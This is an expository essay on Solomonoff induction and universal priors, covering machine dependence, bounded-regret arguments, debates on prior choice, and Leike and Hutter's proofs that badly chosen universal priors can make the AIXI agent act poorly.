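K_V(μ) ≤ K_U(μ) + c and M_V(x) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ · M_U(x)

The same holds, with a different constant, if U and V are exchanged. According to *Law without law* (2017), algorithmic information theory uses inequalities of this kind to justify picking an arbitrary universal machine and defining everything relative to it.

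Sterkenburg observes that how reassuring this guarantee is depends on what we hold fixed. If we fix two machines and let the sequence grow, the difference between the complexities they assign to it, divided by its length, goes to zero. If we fix the sequence and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. Anyone with actual data is in the second situation, because their sequence is already fixed. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) notes that the problem is worst for strings shorter than the program that implements the machine. It also reports experiments in which several simple models of computation partly agreed on which short strings they output most often. This suggests that machines people find natural may behave alike, but it doesn't limit how differently other machines can behave.

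A universal machine can delay learning for any finite time. Suppose a machine V first reads m bits. If they are all 0s, V runs the universal machine U on the rest of its input. Otherwise, it copies the rest of its input to its output, which produces fair coin flips when the input is random. V is universal because it runs every program of U after m 0s, but none of its programs is shorter than m bits. Its caps on regret are therefore at least m bits, and a predictor that always gave the next bit a probability of 1/2 would satisfy all of them for the first m steps. V's prior predicts as poorly as these caps allow. Suppose m is 1,000 and U's prior gives a long run of 1s a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰. On a sequence of 1s, V's prior gives the next 1 a probability of 0.5005 after 1,000 steps, 0.75 after 1,010 and 0.9995 after 1,020. If m were a million, the probability would stay near 1/2 for about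 the first million 1s.

Large constants don't always have this effect. If V produced nothing unless the first m bits were all 0s, its prior would equal U's multiplied by 2⁻ᵐ on every nonempty sequence. The factor cancels when we condition, so after the first bit V's predictions would be identical to U's. Predictions can therefore be excellent even when the cap is a million bits, but we can't determine from the cap whether they are.

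### One bit of regret and one terrible prediction

Small constants are no protection for an individual prediction. Let the universal machine U′ reserve the one-bit program 0 for the sequence "1,000 ones, then zeros forever", and let it run U's programs after a 1. Half of the prior's weight goes to the reserved sequence and half to M:

M′(x) = 1/2 · [1 if the reserved sequence begins with x, otherwise 0] + 1/2 · M(x)

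Suppose again that M gives a long run of 1s, whether 1,000 or 1,001 of them, a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰. After 1,000 ones, the reserved sequence has predicted every bit correctly and still has its weight of 1/2. The other half of the prior has contributed only 1/2 · 2⁻¹⁰. The probability that M′ gives to another 1 is therefore

2⁻¹¹ / (2⁻¹ + 2⁻¹¹) = 1/1,025

or just under 0.001. M, having seen the same thousand 1s, is almost certain that another will follow. Yet M′(x) is at least half of M(x) on every sequence, so the regret of M′ relative to M can never exceed 1 bit. If the 1,001st bit is indeed a 1, the losses are as follows:

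| | Loss of M, in bits | Loss of M′, in bits | Regret of M′ relative to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 ones | 10.000 | 0.999 | −9.001 |
| The 1,001st one | about 0 | 10.001 | 10.001 |
| Total | 10.000 | 11.000 | 1.000 |

M lost 10 bits before it predicted 1s reliably. M′ lost only about 1 bit, because the reserved sequence, which it favors, predicted 1s from the start. The terrible prediction erases that 9-bit lead and puts M′ 1 bit behind M, the most regret that its weight on M allows. It also eliminates the reserved sequence, so M′ makes the same predictions as M from then on.

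Regret is a running total, so a predictor that has done better than its competitor on earlier steps can lose that whole advantage on one step. Knowing that the total stays within 1 bit doesn't help a reasoner who cares about that step, perhaps because a large decision depends on it. The example also doesn't depend on the number 1,000. For any finite sequence and any wrong next bit, some universal machine gives that bit a probability as close to 1 as we like.

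The example also changes how we should read Rathmanner and Hutter's estimate that, after n 1s, M gives a 0 a probability of about 2^(−K(n)). The estimate still holds on U′ up to a constant factor. Rathmanner and Hutter call such constants irrelevant, but this one must be large enough to allow a probability of 0.999 for a 0 after 1,000 1s.

### The search for a natural machine

Machines like U′ look contrived, and in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to find a mathematical basis for excluding them as unnatural. He started with an ordinary universal machine, which gives a particular string of a million coin flips a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). He then described a second machine, similar to U′, that prints that string when its input is 0 and runs the first machine's programs after a 1. The second machine gives the string a probability above 1/2.

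Müller noticed that the contrived machine needs one extra bit to emulate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to emulate the contrived one. Perhaps unnatural machines are those that are hard to emulate.

To apply this idea to all machines at once, he defined a random walk. Fixing the first input bit of a universal machine as 0 or 1 gives two new machines, each of which reads the rest of the input. At least one of the two is universal. The walk moves to the universal one, or to either with probability 1/2 if both are. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would measure how natural each machine is. Averaging the machines' priors with these weights would give a prior that depended on no particular machine.

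But Müller showed that the walk doesn't settle. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which each emulates the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1, so a walk that enters the chain has a positive probability of following it forever. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

A second proof shows why patching the definition wouldn't help. If we relabel every machine's outputs with the same computable rule for swapping strings, the relabeled machines emulate each other exactly as the originals did. A measure based on emulation must therefore treat a machine and its relabeled version as equally natural. There are infinitely many relabelings, and infinitely many machines can't all have the same positive probability. Some restricted sets of machines have a stable pattern, but relabeling every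 machine in such a set gives another set that is an equally good choice. Müller interprets a relabeling as a change in which objects the strings describe, and he concludes that the same ambiguity will affect any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine.

The argument is convincing against attempts to choose a machine by looking only at how machines compute. We could still prefer a machine because of what we know about the world, but that preference would be an ordinary inductive assumption. According to Sterkenburg's 2018 doctoral thesis, Solomonoff long considered the dependence on the choice of machine a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but later accepted the choice as a necessary and subjective way of putting prior information into the method.

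### Background knowledge

Rathmanner and Hutter reply differently. They concede that for a short sequence, some universal machine will predict any continuation one likes. But people always have background knowledge when they predict. If we put a record y of that knowledge before the new data x and let M predict the continuation of yx, the sequence is no longer short. They suggest that y could in the extreme contain all of scientific knowledge, in which case the choice of machine would hardly matter. Alternatively, we can give programs access to y without counting its length, which replaces K(μ) with K(μ | y). K(μ | y) exceeds K(μ) by at most a small constant, the length of an instruction to ignore y, and it is much smaller than K(μ) when y bears on the problem.

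This works against U′. Any realistic record y begins with something other than a thousand 1s followed by 0s, so it rules out the reserved sequence before the new data arrive. From then on, M′ and M make identical predictions. It also works against V if y is much longer than m bits and has enough structure to outweigh the coin flips.

It doesn't work against a machine designed with knowledge of y. Let U″ reserve the program 0 for "y, then 1,000 ones, then zeros". The record now confirms the reserved hypothesis, and the longer and more complex the record is, the further M falls behind that hypothesis. After y and the thousand 1s, U″ gives another 1 a far smaller probability than U′ did, yet its regret relative to M still never exceeds 1 bit.

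Rathmanner and Hutter could answer that no one would build the record into the machine, and that requiring people to choose a machine before seeing the data would prevent it. That rule is sensible for an experiment, but someone who adopts a universal prior today has already seen y, so the rule can't apply to y. We exclude U″ because we judge it to be an absurd machine, and Müller's result suggests that the theory of computation can't supply that judgment.

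### Disagreement without end

The choice of universal machine can affect predictions even with unlimited data. Rathmanner and Hutter write that as a sequence grows, the predicted continuation becomes independent of the machine, and Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists the convergence of different Solomonoff priors as a response to the problem of machine choice. If the source μ is computable, this holds with probability 1, since both priors' predictions converge to those of μ and hence to each other. But in his thesis, Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine there are another universal machine and an infinite sequence on which the two priors' predictions never converge. He also corrects a 2016 article of his, which said that invariance makes any two such priors asymptotically equivalent.

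The two priors can disagree permanently even though the invariance theorem keeps the difference between their total losses within fixed limits, because gains and losses can cancel. Suppose one prior repeatedly gives a 1 probability 0.6 while the other gives it 0.5. The first gains 0.263 bits on the second whenever a 1 comes and falls behind by 0.322 bits whenever a 0 comes. If these steps produce roughly eleven 1s for every nine 0s, spread out evenly enough, neither prior ever gets far ahead. Sterkenburg's proof uses a sequence that Hutter and Andrej Muchnik constructed in 2007. The sequence passes every effective test for fair coin flips, yet some universal prior's predictions fail to converge on it.

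Every computable measure gives the set of these sequences probability 0. No program can generate one, so a reasoner who is sure that the source is computable can ignore them. By contrast, any two of Carnap's methods with finite λ eventually agree on every sequence, whatever its source, because the imaginary sample of size λ matters less and less as the actual sample grows.

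## 2007 to 2016: Is bounded error a justification?

Even when the predictions of two universal priors differ forever, neither prior's total loss greatly exceeds the other's. Some defenders of the universal prior conclude that we don't need to find out which prior is right, because the extra loss from using M instead is bounded.

Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) starts from the failure of older rules for choosing an objective prior, one that anyone without special knowledge should adopt. Under the principle of indifference, someone who knows nothing about a coin should spread probability evenly over its possible biases θ, which gives a probability of 1/4 that θ is below 1/4. But spreading probability evenly over √θ seems just as neutral, and it makes that probability 1/2.

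The bounded-error argument avoids this choice. Suppose some program computes the right prior, whatever "right" means. By dominance, M's total loss never exceeds the right prior's by more than the length of that program. If the program is 10,000 bits long, M's extra loss over a million steps averages at most 0.01 bits per step. Hutter also cites a bound on the probability of a large error. If the data come from a computable source μ, the probability that M's total error (in Hellinger distance) exceeds K(μ) · ln 2 by more than c is at most e^(−c/2), which is under 1% when c is 10.

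Hutter writes that the universal prior "dominates (=superior to) all other priors". Rathmanner and Hutter claim that Solomonoff solved the problem of inductive reasoning in much the same sense as classical logic solves that of deductive reasoning. They compare M to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for mathematics. The comparison helps their case less than they intend, since set theory can't prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent) and mathematicians accept it on other grounds. They add that, for lack of better alternatives, people often get used to a theory until it becomes the standard. M may well become standard this way, but that wouldn't show that it is right.

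### Endorsement in one direction

A better argument compares what different priors imply about each other. The earlier coins P and R give a 1 probability 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Under either coin's probabilities, the other coin's expected loss is 2.536 bits higher per step, so the user of R can make any complaint about P that the user of P makes about R.

The relation between a computable prior and a universal mixture is asymmetric. Let ξ be a mixture of all the computable measures, with positive weights that add up to 1. (M is less convenient here because its probabilities can add up to less than 1, which makes expected losses harder to interpret.) For any computable measure μ with weight w(μ), the regret of ξ relative to μ is at most −log₂ w(μ) on every sequence, and so also on average under μ. A user of μ therefore expects that switching to ξ would increase their total log loss by at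 most a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence is.

The user of ξ can't say the same about μ. Take μ to be the fair coin, and suppose ξ gives "always 1" a weight of 2⁻¹⁰. We can calculate how far the coin should fall behind over a million steps, by ξ's own probabilities:

1. Let p be the probability that ξ gives to a million 1s, which is at least 2⁻¹⁰. On that sequence the coin loses 1,000,000 bits and ξ loses −log₂ p. The sequence therefore contributes p × (1,000,000 + log₂ p) bits to the coin's expected regret.
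2. On other sequences the coin may beat ξ, but it can't gain much on average. The inequality behind self-endorsement, ln t ≤ t − 1, shows that these sequences together contribute at least −p in natural logarithms, or −1.44p bits.
3. The coin's expected regret is therefore at least p × (1,000,000 + log₂ p − 1.44). This grows with p, so its smallest possible value is at p = 2⁻¹⁰, where it is about 976.5 bits.

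Every further 1,024 steps add another bit to this bound, so the coin's expected regret has no limit.

The same calculation works against every computable measure μ. Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which μ loses at least 0.97 bits per step. That sequence has some positive weight v in ξ, so after n steps μ's expected regret is at least roughly 0.97 · v · n bits. Every user of a computable prior therefore expects a bounded loss from switching to ξ, while a user of ξ expects the loss from switching to any computable prior to grow without bound.

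This is stronger than self-endorsement, which P and R both have. If the users of several computable priors had to agree on one, each could accept ξ without expecting to lose much. But "without limit" leaves out the size of a constant, just as "at most a constant" does. If v is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound doesn't reach one bit until about 10³⁰¹ steps. The gap might open sooner on other sequences, but the proof doesn't show this.

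### What the choice of class does

Mixing just P and R, with weight 1/2 each, is enough to reproduce the asymmetry. Under either coin's probabilities, the mixture's expected total loss is at most 1 bit more than that coin's, however long the sequence. Under the mixture's probabilities, each coin's expected loss over a hundred steps is about 126 bits more than the mixture's. The mixture is a good compromise between P and R, but it may still predict terribly if both are wrong. On a hundred bits of which half are 1s, P, R and the mixture each lose 173.7 bits, while a fair coin loses only 100.

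Hutter also mentions Pareto optimality, which sounds more impressive. It means that any predictor that does better than the mixture in one environment in the class must do worse in another. For log loss, this follows from self-endorsement. If a rival did at least as well in every environment and better in one, averaging the losses with the mixture's weights would give the rival a lower expected loss than the mixture by the mixture's own probabilities, which is impossible. The same argument shows that the mixture of P and R is Pareto optimal relative to P and R.

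We therefore need a reason to mix the computable measures in particular. The obvious one is that the data come from a computable source. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a very weak assumption, but it is still an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Colin Howson on this point, along with the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that nature was not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". One could defend the assumption by claiming that all physical processes are computable, but Sterkenburg finds that claim hard to evaluate. Evidence from physics wouldn't settle the matter here anyway, because we would have to infer from the processes we have observed that the rest are computable, and that induction needs a prior.

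If we choose the computable measures because the class is so large, the same reason favors even larger classes. An oracle, in computability theory, is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. With a strong enough oracle, a machine could calculate ξ. Let ξ⁺ be a mixture of all the measures that machines with this oracle can calculate. Because ξ is one of them, the regret of ξ⁺ relative to ξ has a fixed cap. A machine with the oracle can also run Putnam's construction against ξ, so ξ⁺ gives positive weight to a sequence on which ξ loses about a bit or more on every step. Whatever reason the asymmetry gave us to prefer ξ to the coin is therefore also a reason to prefer ξ⁺ to ξ. A stronger oracle then gives us the same reason to abandon ξ⁺, and so on, so the asymmetry alone cannot justify stopping at any particular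 class.

The post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* argues that every formal prior leaves out something we could encounter. For example, an alien might claim to own a device that decides whether any statement in some powerful logic is true. By Tarski's theorem, the logic can't define its own truth, so a prior built from that logic gives the alien's claim probability zero, while we would give it a small positive probability. The post's other argument applies to any prior over whole numbers. It describes a number as the smallest one to which the prior assigns less than some extremely small probability. This description is short, so it seems that a prior favoring short descriptions should give the number a higher probability.

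One commenter answered that the description doesn't enable a program to find the number, so Solomonoff's prior needn't count it. Another said that if someone built a device that could find it, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever the device outputs. Both replies are reasonable, but the second makes the right class depend on which devices can exist, which we would have to learn from experience.

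Sterkenburg's reading of the guarantee avoids these difficulties because it restricts the rival predictors instead of the source. The data may come from any source, but the prediction methods that people can develop are plausibly all computable. The regret bound holds on every sequence, so whenever one of those methods has a low total loss, so does the mixture. The regress through oracles also ends, since nobody can use a predictor that needs an oracle. By that standard, ξ and M aren't available methods either. He points out that bounded regret is a weaker substitute for the property we would like, which is that the mixture's predictions converge to the correct bits on every sequence where some rival's predictions do. He says we can't have that property in general.

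I think this is the most defensible version of the bounded-error argument, but it no longer includes any claim that M is the right prior.

### Universal priors that endorse each other

Any two universal priors dominate each other, so Hutter's phrase "dominates (=superior to)" would make each superior to the other.

The expected losses from switching between two priors can differ in size. Let ξ′ give half its weight to the sequence "1,000 ones, then zeros forever" and half to ξ, and suppose ξ gives that sequence probability 2⁻³⁰. By ξ's probabilities, switching to ξ′ loses at most 1 bit. By ξ′'s probabilities, switching to ξ loses about 14 bits, because half the time the data follow the special sequence and ξ does 29 bits worse, and otherwise ξ does 1 bit better. Neither loss grows with the length of the data. By either prior's probabilities, the fair coin's expected loss also exceeds the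 prior's own by an amount that grows without limit.

So the argument that favors ξ over the coin also favors ξ′ over the coin, and it gives no reason to choose one over the other. Yet, like M′ and M earlier, ξ and ξ′ can make opposite predictions after a thousand 1s. We could prefer the prior under which the expected loss from switching is smaller, or the one under which it is larger, but neither rule has an obvious rationale.

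*Open Problems* asks whether the universal prior is the "true" prior or just a good enough approximation to any rational agent. Bounded error supports only the second answer, because universal priors can make different predictions even though each stays within some number of bits of every computable reasoner.

### A belief that ruins a life

In 2013 Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the work on self-modifying AI, proposed that rational belief requires faith in only two things. One is a mathematical claim about infinite ordinals, which he used to represent how much mathematics a person accepts. The other is that the prior probability of "induction works" is not absurdly small. He thought everything else worth believing would follow from these.

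The second claim is a form of the bounded-cost argument. Suppose an anti-inductive reasoner expects every pattern to break and gives probability 0.01 to another 1 after a run of 1s, while an inductive reasoner gives it 0.99. Each further 1 multiplies the odds in favor of induction by 99. Someone who initially gave induction a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would favor it after about 151 such observations. To remain anti-inductive for life, a person would have to start with a probability for induction too small for a lifetime of sensory data to overcome.

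Commenters objected that some alternatives, such as "the sun rises every day until day X", agree with induction until day X, so no sunrise before then counts against them. Yudkowsky replied that a person who takes only one such date seriously will behave inductively on almost all the days before it, and so will make few errors. To keep making errors, the person would need a new date each time an old one passed, and would have to give these dates nearly all of the probability from the start.

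One commenter accepted that the number of errors was bounded but denied that this was enough. The commenter gave the example of someone who believes, with 99% probability, that on January 1, 2050, God will send everyone who ever lived to hell unless this person joins a monastery and cuts off all contact with the outside world. The person joins, giving up whatever good they might have done, and can't correct the belief until it is too late. The commenter added that the usual argument for the universal prior persuades people more than it should, leading them to think that the problem of finding a reasonable prior is already solved or doesn't need solving. The commenter admitted to having been one of these people.

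The believer does very well by the standard of log loss. If the remaining 1% goes to a sensible prior, the believer's regret relative to that prior is at most log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. It may be close to zero, because as long as the believer stays in the monastery, the doctrine predicts the same ordinary days that the sensible prior does.

Yudkowsky replied that a single error can always cause an arbitrarily large loss. He said that avoiding certain specifically harmful mistakes is a further requirement, beyond having one reasonable prior, and that it arises only when practical welfare counts as well as epistemic welfare. The commenter doubted that it was useful to consider the two kinds of welfare separately.

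Yudkowsky is right that the bound covers only prediction, and the example doesn't refute it. But in saying so he concedes most of the objector's point. People want a prior partly to decide what to do, and a bound on log loss doesn't show whether a prior is safe to act on. The earlier bounds for decisions don't show this either, because they assume that each decision is scored on the next bit and that decisions don't affect the data. Neither assumption holds in the monastery. In 2015 Leike and Hutter used a dogmatic prior to prove a theorem about agents that shows the same difficulty.

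### Being certain of success

Even a reasoner who only wants to predict might worry about a prior that assigns probability 0 to its own failure. The convergence theorem shows that ξ's predictions converge with probability 1 under every computable measure. Since ξ is a mixture of those measures, its predictions also converge with probability 1 under ξ. The philosopher Gordon Belot argued in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013; "orgulity" is an old word for pride) that such results embarrass Bayesians, because they force a reasoner to be certain of success at tasks where failure is, in one mathematical sense, typical.

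Here is how that can happen. Suppose the reasoner uses ξ to estimate the probability that the data will contain infinitely many 1s. An adversary supplies the bits:

1. It supplies 0s until the estimate falls below 0.1. This must happen eventually, because ξ gives positive weight to the data so far followed by 0s forever.
2. It then supplies an irregular mixture of 0s and 1s until the estimate rises above 0.9. Some continuation must achieve this, because ξ also gives positive weight to the data so far followed by fair coin flips.
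3. It returns to step 1, and continues without end.

The data contain infinitely many 1s, but the estimate never settles. No finite record can rule out such an adversary, since any record could continue this way. Sequences on which the estimate swings forever are "typical" in the topological sense, yet ξ assigns the set of them probability 0.

In a sequence that is "typical" in the topological sense, the observed frequency of 1s also swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 0. So calling failure typical in this sense doesn't show that it is likely. Belot can reply that he objects to being *certain* that failure won't happen, and that he never said it was likely.

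Adam Elga answers in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the certainty comes from countable additivity, an assumption Bayesians can reject. Under this assumption, the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their individual probabilities. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of subjective Bayesianism, rejected it. Without it, a reasoner can give probability 1/2 to "1s forever" and 1/2 to "a 0 will come eventually", while giving probability 0 to the first 0 coming at any particular step. After a million 1s, the probability of "1s forever" is still 1/2, and it will stay there if the 1s never end. The reasoner therefore gives probability 1/2 to never learning the truth.

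The humble reasoner in this example is certain at each step that the next bit will be a 1, so if a 0 ever comes, the log loss is infinite. Someone who defends ξ by its convergence theorem also can't easily adopt Elga's answer, because ξ is a countable mixture of ordinary measures and is therefore countably additive. Defending ξ by dominance avoids this problem. Dominance compares losses on finite sequences and involves no prediction about which sequence will occur, so a person can rely on it and still suspect that every available method will fail.

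Statisticians had a similar dispute in 1985 about calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and likewise for other values. Philip Dawid had shown in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. David Oakes replied with a proof that self-calibrating priors don't exist, meaning that no prior yields calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence of data. In a comment on that proof, Dawid used the same construction as Putnam to show that any forecaster will be miscalibrated if it rains exactly when the forecast probability of rain is below 1/2.

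Dawid's own proposal that year also used computability. He asked that forecasts be calibrated on every subsequence of days that a program can select as it goes along, and he showed that two computable forecasters that both pass this test on the same data must eventually agree. That is an advance on self-endorsement, because passing depends on the data. (This paper prompted Schervish's remark about nature.) But the test concerns infinite sequences, so no finite record of forecasts can show that a forecaster has passed. The theorem also requires computable forecasters, so it doesn't conflict with Sterkenburg's proof that two universal priors, which are not computable, can disagree forever.

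### Where the prior came from

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a stricter test than any of these, called pre-rationality. As *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains, a reasoner should treat the way it acquired its prior as evidence. If a programmer could have given a robot any of several priors, the robot's beliefs conditional on receiving prior p should equal p. Since the robot already knows which prior it has, Hanson states the condition using a "pre-prior", which represents what the robot would believe about the world and its own origin before taking its actual prior into account.

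Wei Dai, who wrote two posts about the proposal, described a case that seems to count against it. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. If the robot gets 2/3, it is coherent and endorses itself, because by its own probabilities the other version would lose an extra 1/3 of a bit per flip. To be pre-rational, it would have to regard the programmer's flip as good evidence about all other coins, which it plainly isn't. Dai took pre-rationality to require believing that one's creator was rational. Hanson denied this and said the point was only to consider the information in how one was created.

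In Hanson's own example, a hypothetical gene makes some people more optimistic. Inheritance would distribute the gene among siblings at random, so people wouldn't be more likely to have it when optimism was warranted. He argues that someone who learns this can't reasonably keep the extra optimism and should move toward the species average. *Confusions* agrees that something is wrong with the robot even though it breaks no law of probability. It also agrees with Dai that Hanson doesn't explain how a reasoner should get from a flawed prior to a pre-rational one. In the comments, Hanson replied that he was adding one constraint on rationality, and that an algorithm for becoming rational from any starting point was too much to ask.

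In the same discussion, *Confusions* attributes the opposite view to Yudkowsky. On this view, every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, so finding a bias in the process that produced your prior isn't by itself a reason to give the prior up. If that is right, Hanson's test is too strict for anyone to pass completely. But the robot's situation still seems different from the general one, because the robot knows exactly which accident gave it its prior and what the alternative was.

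The bounded-error argument is useful in a case like the robot's. The robot could replace its prior with an even mixture of the two that the programmer might have installed. By the robot's current probabilities, this would add at most 1 bit of error in total, whereas having the wrong one of the two priors would add 1/3 of a bit on every flip. Always predicting heads with probability 1/2 would be a worse compromise. It would add only 0.08 bits per flip by either prior's probabilities, but the total would keep growing because the robot could never learn which prior was closer to the truth.

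The choice of universal machine behind M is a similar accident. If a reasoner could have chosen either of two machines, an even mixture of their priors is itself a universal prior, and its total log loss is at most 1 bit more than that of either prior. But with infinitely many possible machines, the reasoner needs weights for all of them. Müller tried to use a random walk to find weights that didn't depend on anyone's choice, but the walk never settles into fixed weights, so the reasoner still has to choose them arbitrarily.

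## 2015: Universal priors that make an agent act badly

A reasoner who only predicts can choose its universal machine arbitrarily, because a bad choice adds only a fixed number of bits to its total loss. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no similar guarantee holds for a reasoner who also acts. With a badly chosen machine, an agent can follow a nearly worthless policy forever, even though its prior satisfies dominance and predicts everything the agent sees.

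### An agent with a universal prior

The agent is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000 as a model of ideal intelligence. At each step it chooses an action from a finite set and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, based on everything so far, including the latest action. A policy is a rule that picks the next action.

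The value of a policy in an environment is its expected future reward, averaged with weights that favor the near future. A reward of 1 forever has value 1, and a reward of 0 forever has value 0. Let ξ now stand for a mixture of all lower semicomputable environments, each with positive weight. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in ξ.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, though AIXI doesn't earn the highest possible reward in every environment. This is self-endorsement with reward in place of log loss, and it is just as easy to obtain, because an agent that maximizes expected reward under any other prior is optimal by that prior.

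We can make a new universal mixture from ξ by multiplying it by a positive weight and adding any lower semicomputable environment with some of the weight left over. The result is still universal because every environment has positive weight. The machine U′ described earlier reserved a one-bit program for a favored sequence in the same way. Here, the favored item can be an environment that reacts to the agent's actions.

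### A prior under which every policy is optimal

Leike and Hutter's simpler example is the indifference prior, for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose the actions are 0 and 1. The prior's universal machine first reads and stores m random bits. It then runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest of its input, but flips the agent's k-th action whenever the k-th stored bit is 1.

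Since the stored bits are fair coin flips, the ordinary machine receives a random action at each of these steps, whatever the agent chose. In a world that gives a reward of 1 for action 0 and nothing for action 1, each action has an expected reward of 1/2. Experience doesn't help, because a reward of 1 on the first step reveals only the first stored bit, and the result of the next action depends on the second. The swapping stops after step m, but rewards after that step don't count toward the agent's value. All policies therefore have the same value, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

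This machine is easy to dismiss because it has no programs shorter than m bits, and an agent with a longer life would escape the effect. It resembles the machine V, which delayed learning for about m steps.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior needs only a few bits, and its effect need not wear off. Let π be any computable policy. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent does what π prescribes, and that gives reward 0 forever from the agent's first departure. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. A program can approximate ν from below, because it can do so for ξ and can check the agent's actions against π. For any small positive ε, the following is therefore a universal mixture:

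D = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Take ε = 0.01, so that ν has weight 0.5 and ξ has weight 0.005. Suppose the agent has obeyed π so far, and that continued obedience has a value above 0.01 under ξ.

1. While the agent obeys, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so no observation changes the odds between them. The posterior weight of ν is 0.5/0.505 = 1/1.01, or about 0.99, after one step or after a billion.
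2. Obedience has the same value in ν as in ξ, so D also values it above 0.01.
3. Departing from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ. By D's probabilities, its value is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099.

The agent therefore obeys. At the next step the same reasoning applies again.

For example, let π be "always press the left button". Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 0.02 and the right button always gives 1. The agent soon learns the left button's reward. It never learns the right button's reward, because it estimates that pressing that button is worth less than half as much as pressing the left one. As long as ξ's estimate for the left button stays above 0.01, the agent receives 0.02 per step forever instead of 1.

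Pressing the right button once would correct the agent's beliefs. The resulting reward of 1 has probability 0 in ν, so it would rule out ν, and D's predictions would be identical to ξ's from then on. D's regret relative to ξ would also be small. It never exceeds log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, because D gives every history at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ gives it. Nearly all of the regret would come from that one reward.

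If the agent keeps obeying, this small regret doesn't arise. The only regret is then 0.99 bits, because D gives an obedient history 0.505 times the probability that ξ does, and all of it comes from weight that the construction leaves unused. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, reworked the proof with weights of 1 − ε and ε, which leave nothing unused. The regret on obedient histories is then exactly zero, so no one could tell the agent's prior from ξ by the log loss of its predictions.

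An operator could break the dogma by rewarding obedience so little that ξ's estimate fell well below 0.01. But a smaller ε makes this harder. With ε at one millionth, the cap on regret is still only 21 bits, and the agent obeys as long as it expects more than a millionth of the maximum reward. Occasional accidental rewards might be enough to keep it obeying.

### Why a few bits matter more to an agent

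Dominance guarantees here that D assigns at least 1/200 of the probability that ξ does. Log loss turns this factor into a fixed number of bits, which is negligible when spread over a million steps. Expected reward involves no logarithm, so dominance guarantees only that the value of pressing the right button under D is at least 1/200 of its value under ξ. An agent using D could still never press it.

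The earlier bounds for decisions don't apply here, because the agent's decisions affect what data it gets. Someone who doesn't carry an umbrella still finds out whether it rained, but the obedient agent learns nothing about the right button.

This also separates D from the bad priors for prediction. M′ gave a probability of 0.999 to a 0 after a thousand 1s, but the next bit corrected it. The believer in the monastery could discover the error in 2050. An agent using D never discovers its error, because its own behavior prevents the only observations that could expose it.

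D does as well as ξ on two of the three tests. It endorses itself, both as a predictor and as a guide to action. It also has a guarantee that doesn't presuppose it, since its cap on regret relative to any computable environment is at most 7.6 bits above ξ's. The third test is whether the guarantee separates good priors from bad ones. It already failed to do so over a finite stretch of predictions, but the differences between priors eventually vanished if the source was computable, whereas for an agent they may never vanish.

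The agent isn't making a mistake, given its prior. Someone who is 99% sure that pressing a button leads to permanent disaster, and who earns a little by leaving it alone, is right not to press it. The fault is therefore entirely in the prior. But the probability it gives to disaster is artificially high only relative to ξ, which is itself one of infinitely many universal mixtures.

### Intelligence and Pareto optimality

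The dogmatic prior also undermines the standard claims that AIXI is the best possible agent. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by the reward it earns across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This equals the policy's value in ξ, so AIXI has the maximum score by definition, as long as the measure and the agent use the same prior.

If AIXI and the score use different priors, the score can be almost anything. With a small enough ε, Leike and Hutter can make AIXI imitate any computable policy for as many steps as they like, and discounting makes the later steps nearly irrelevant. Some computable policies score arbitrarily close to the minimum in ξ, so AIXI does too when its prior is dogmatic about one of them. Every computable policy, including doing nothing, also scores within any chosen margin of the maximum under some universal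 prior.

Rigging the measure instead of the agent is even simpler. AIXI with the prior ξ takes a particular first action. The new measure gives weight 0.01 to ξ and weight 0.99 to an environment that gives reward 0 forever after that action and reward 1 forever after any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01 on the new measure, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

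Pareto optimality involves no weights, and the universal mixture has it as a predictor. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. AIXI meets this criterion, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy does too. Suppose a rival did at least as well as a policy π everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must choose differently after some finite history. Consider an environment that replays this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent does what π does, and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if π isn't, since a program needs only the history and one action. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption.

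Every prior is also Pareto optimal as a predictor under log loss, because another prior that does better on some sequences must do worse on others.

Hutter had expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike concludes that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or depends on the prior, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Later work still treats AIXI as an ideal, but with this qualification. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but adds that a bad universal prior can keep it from ever converging to optimal action.

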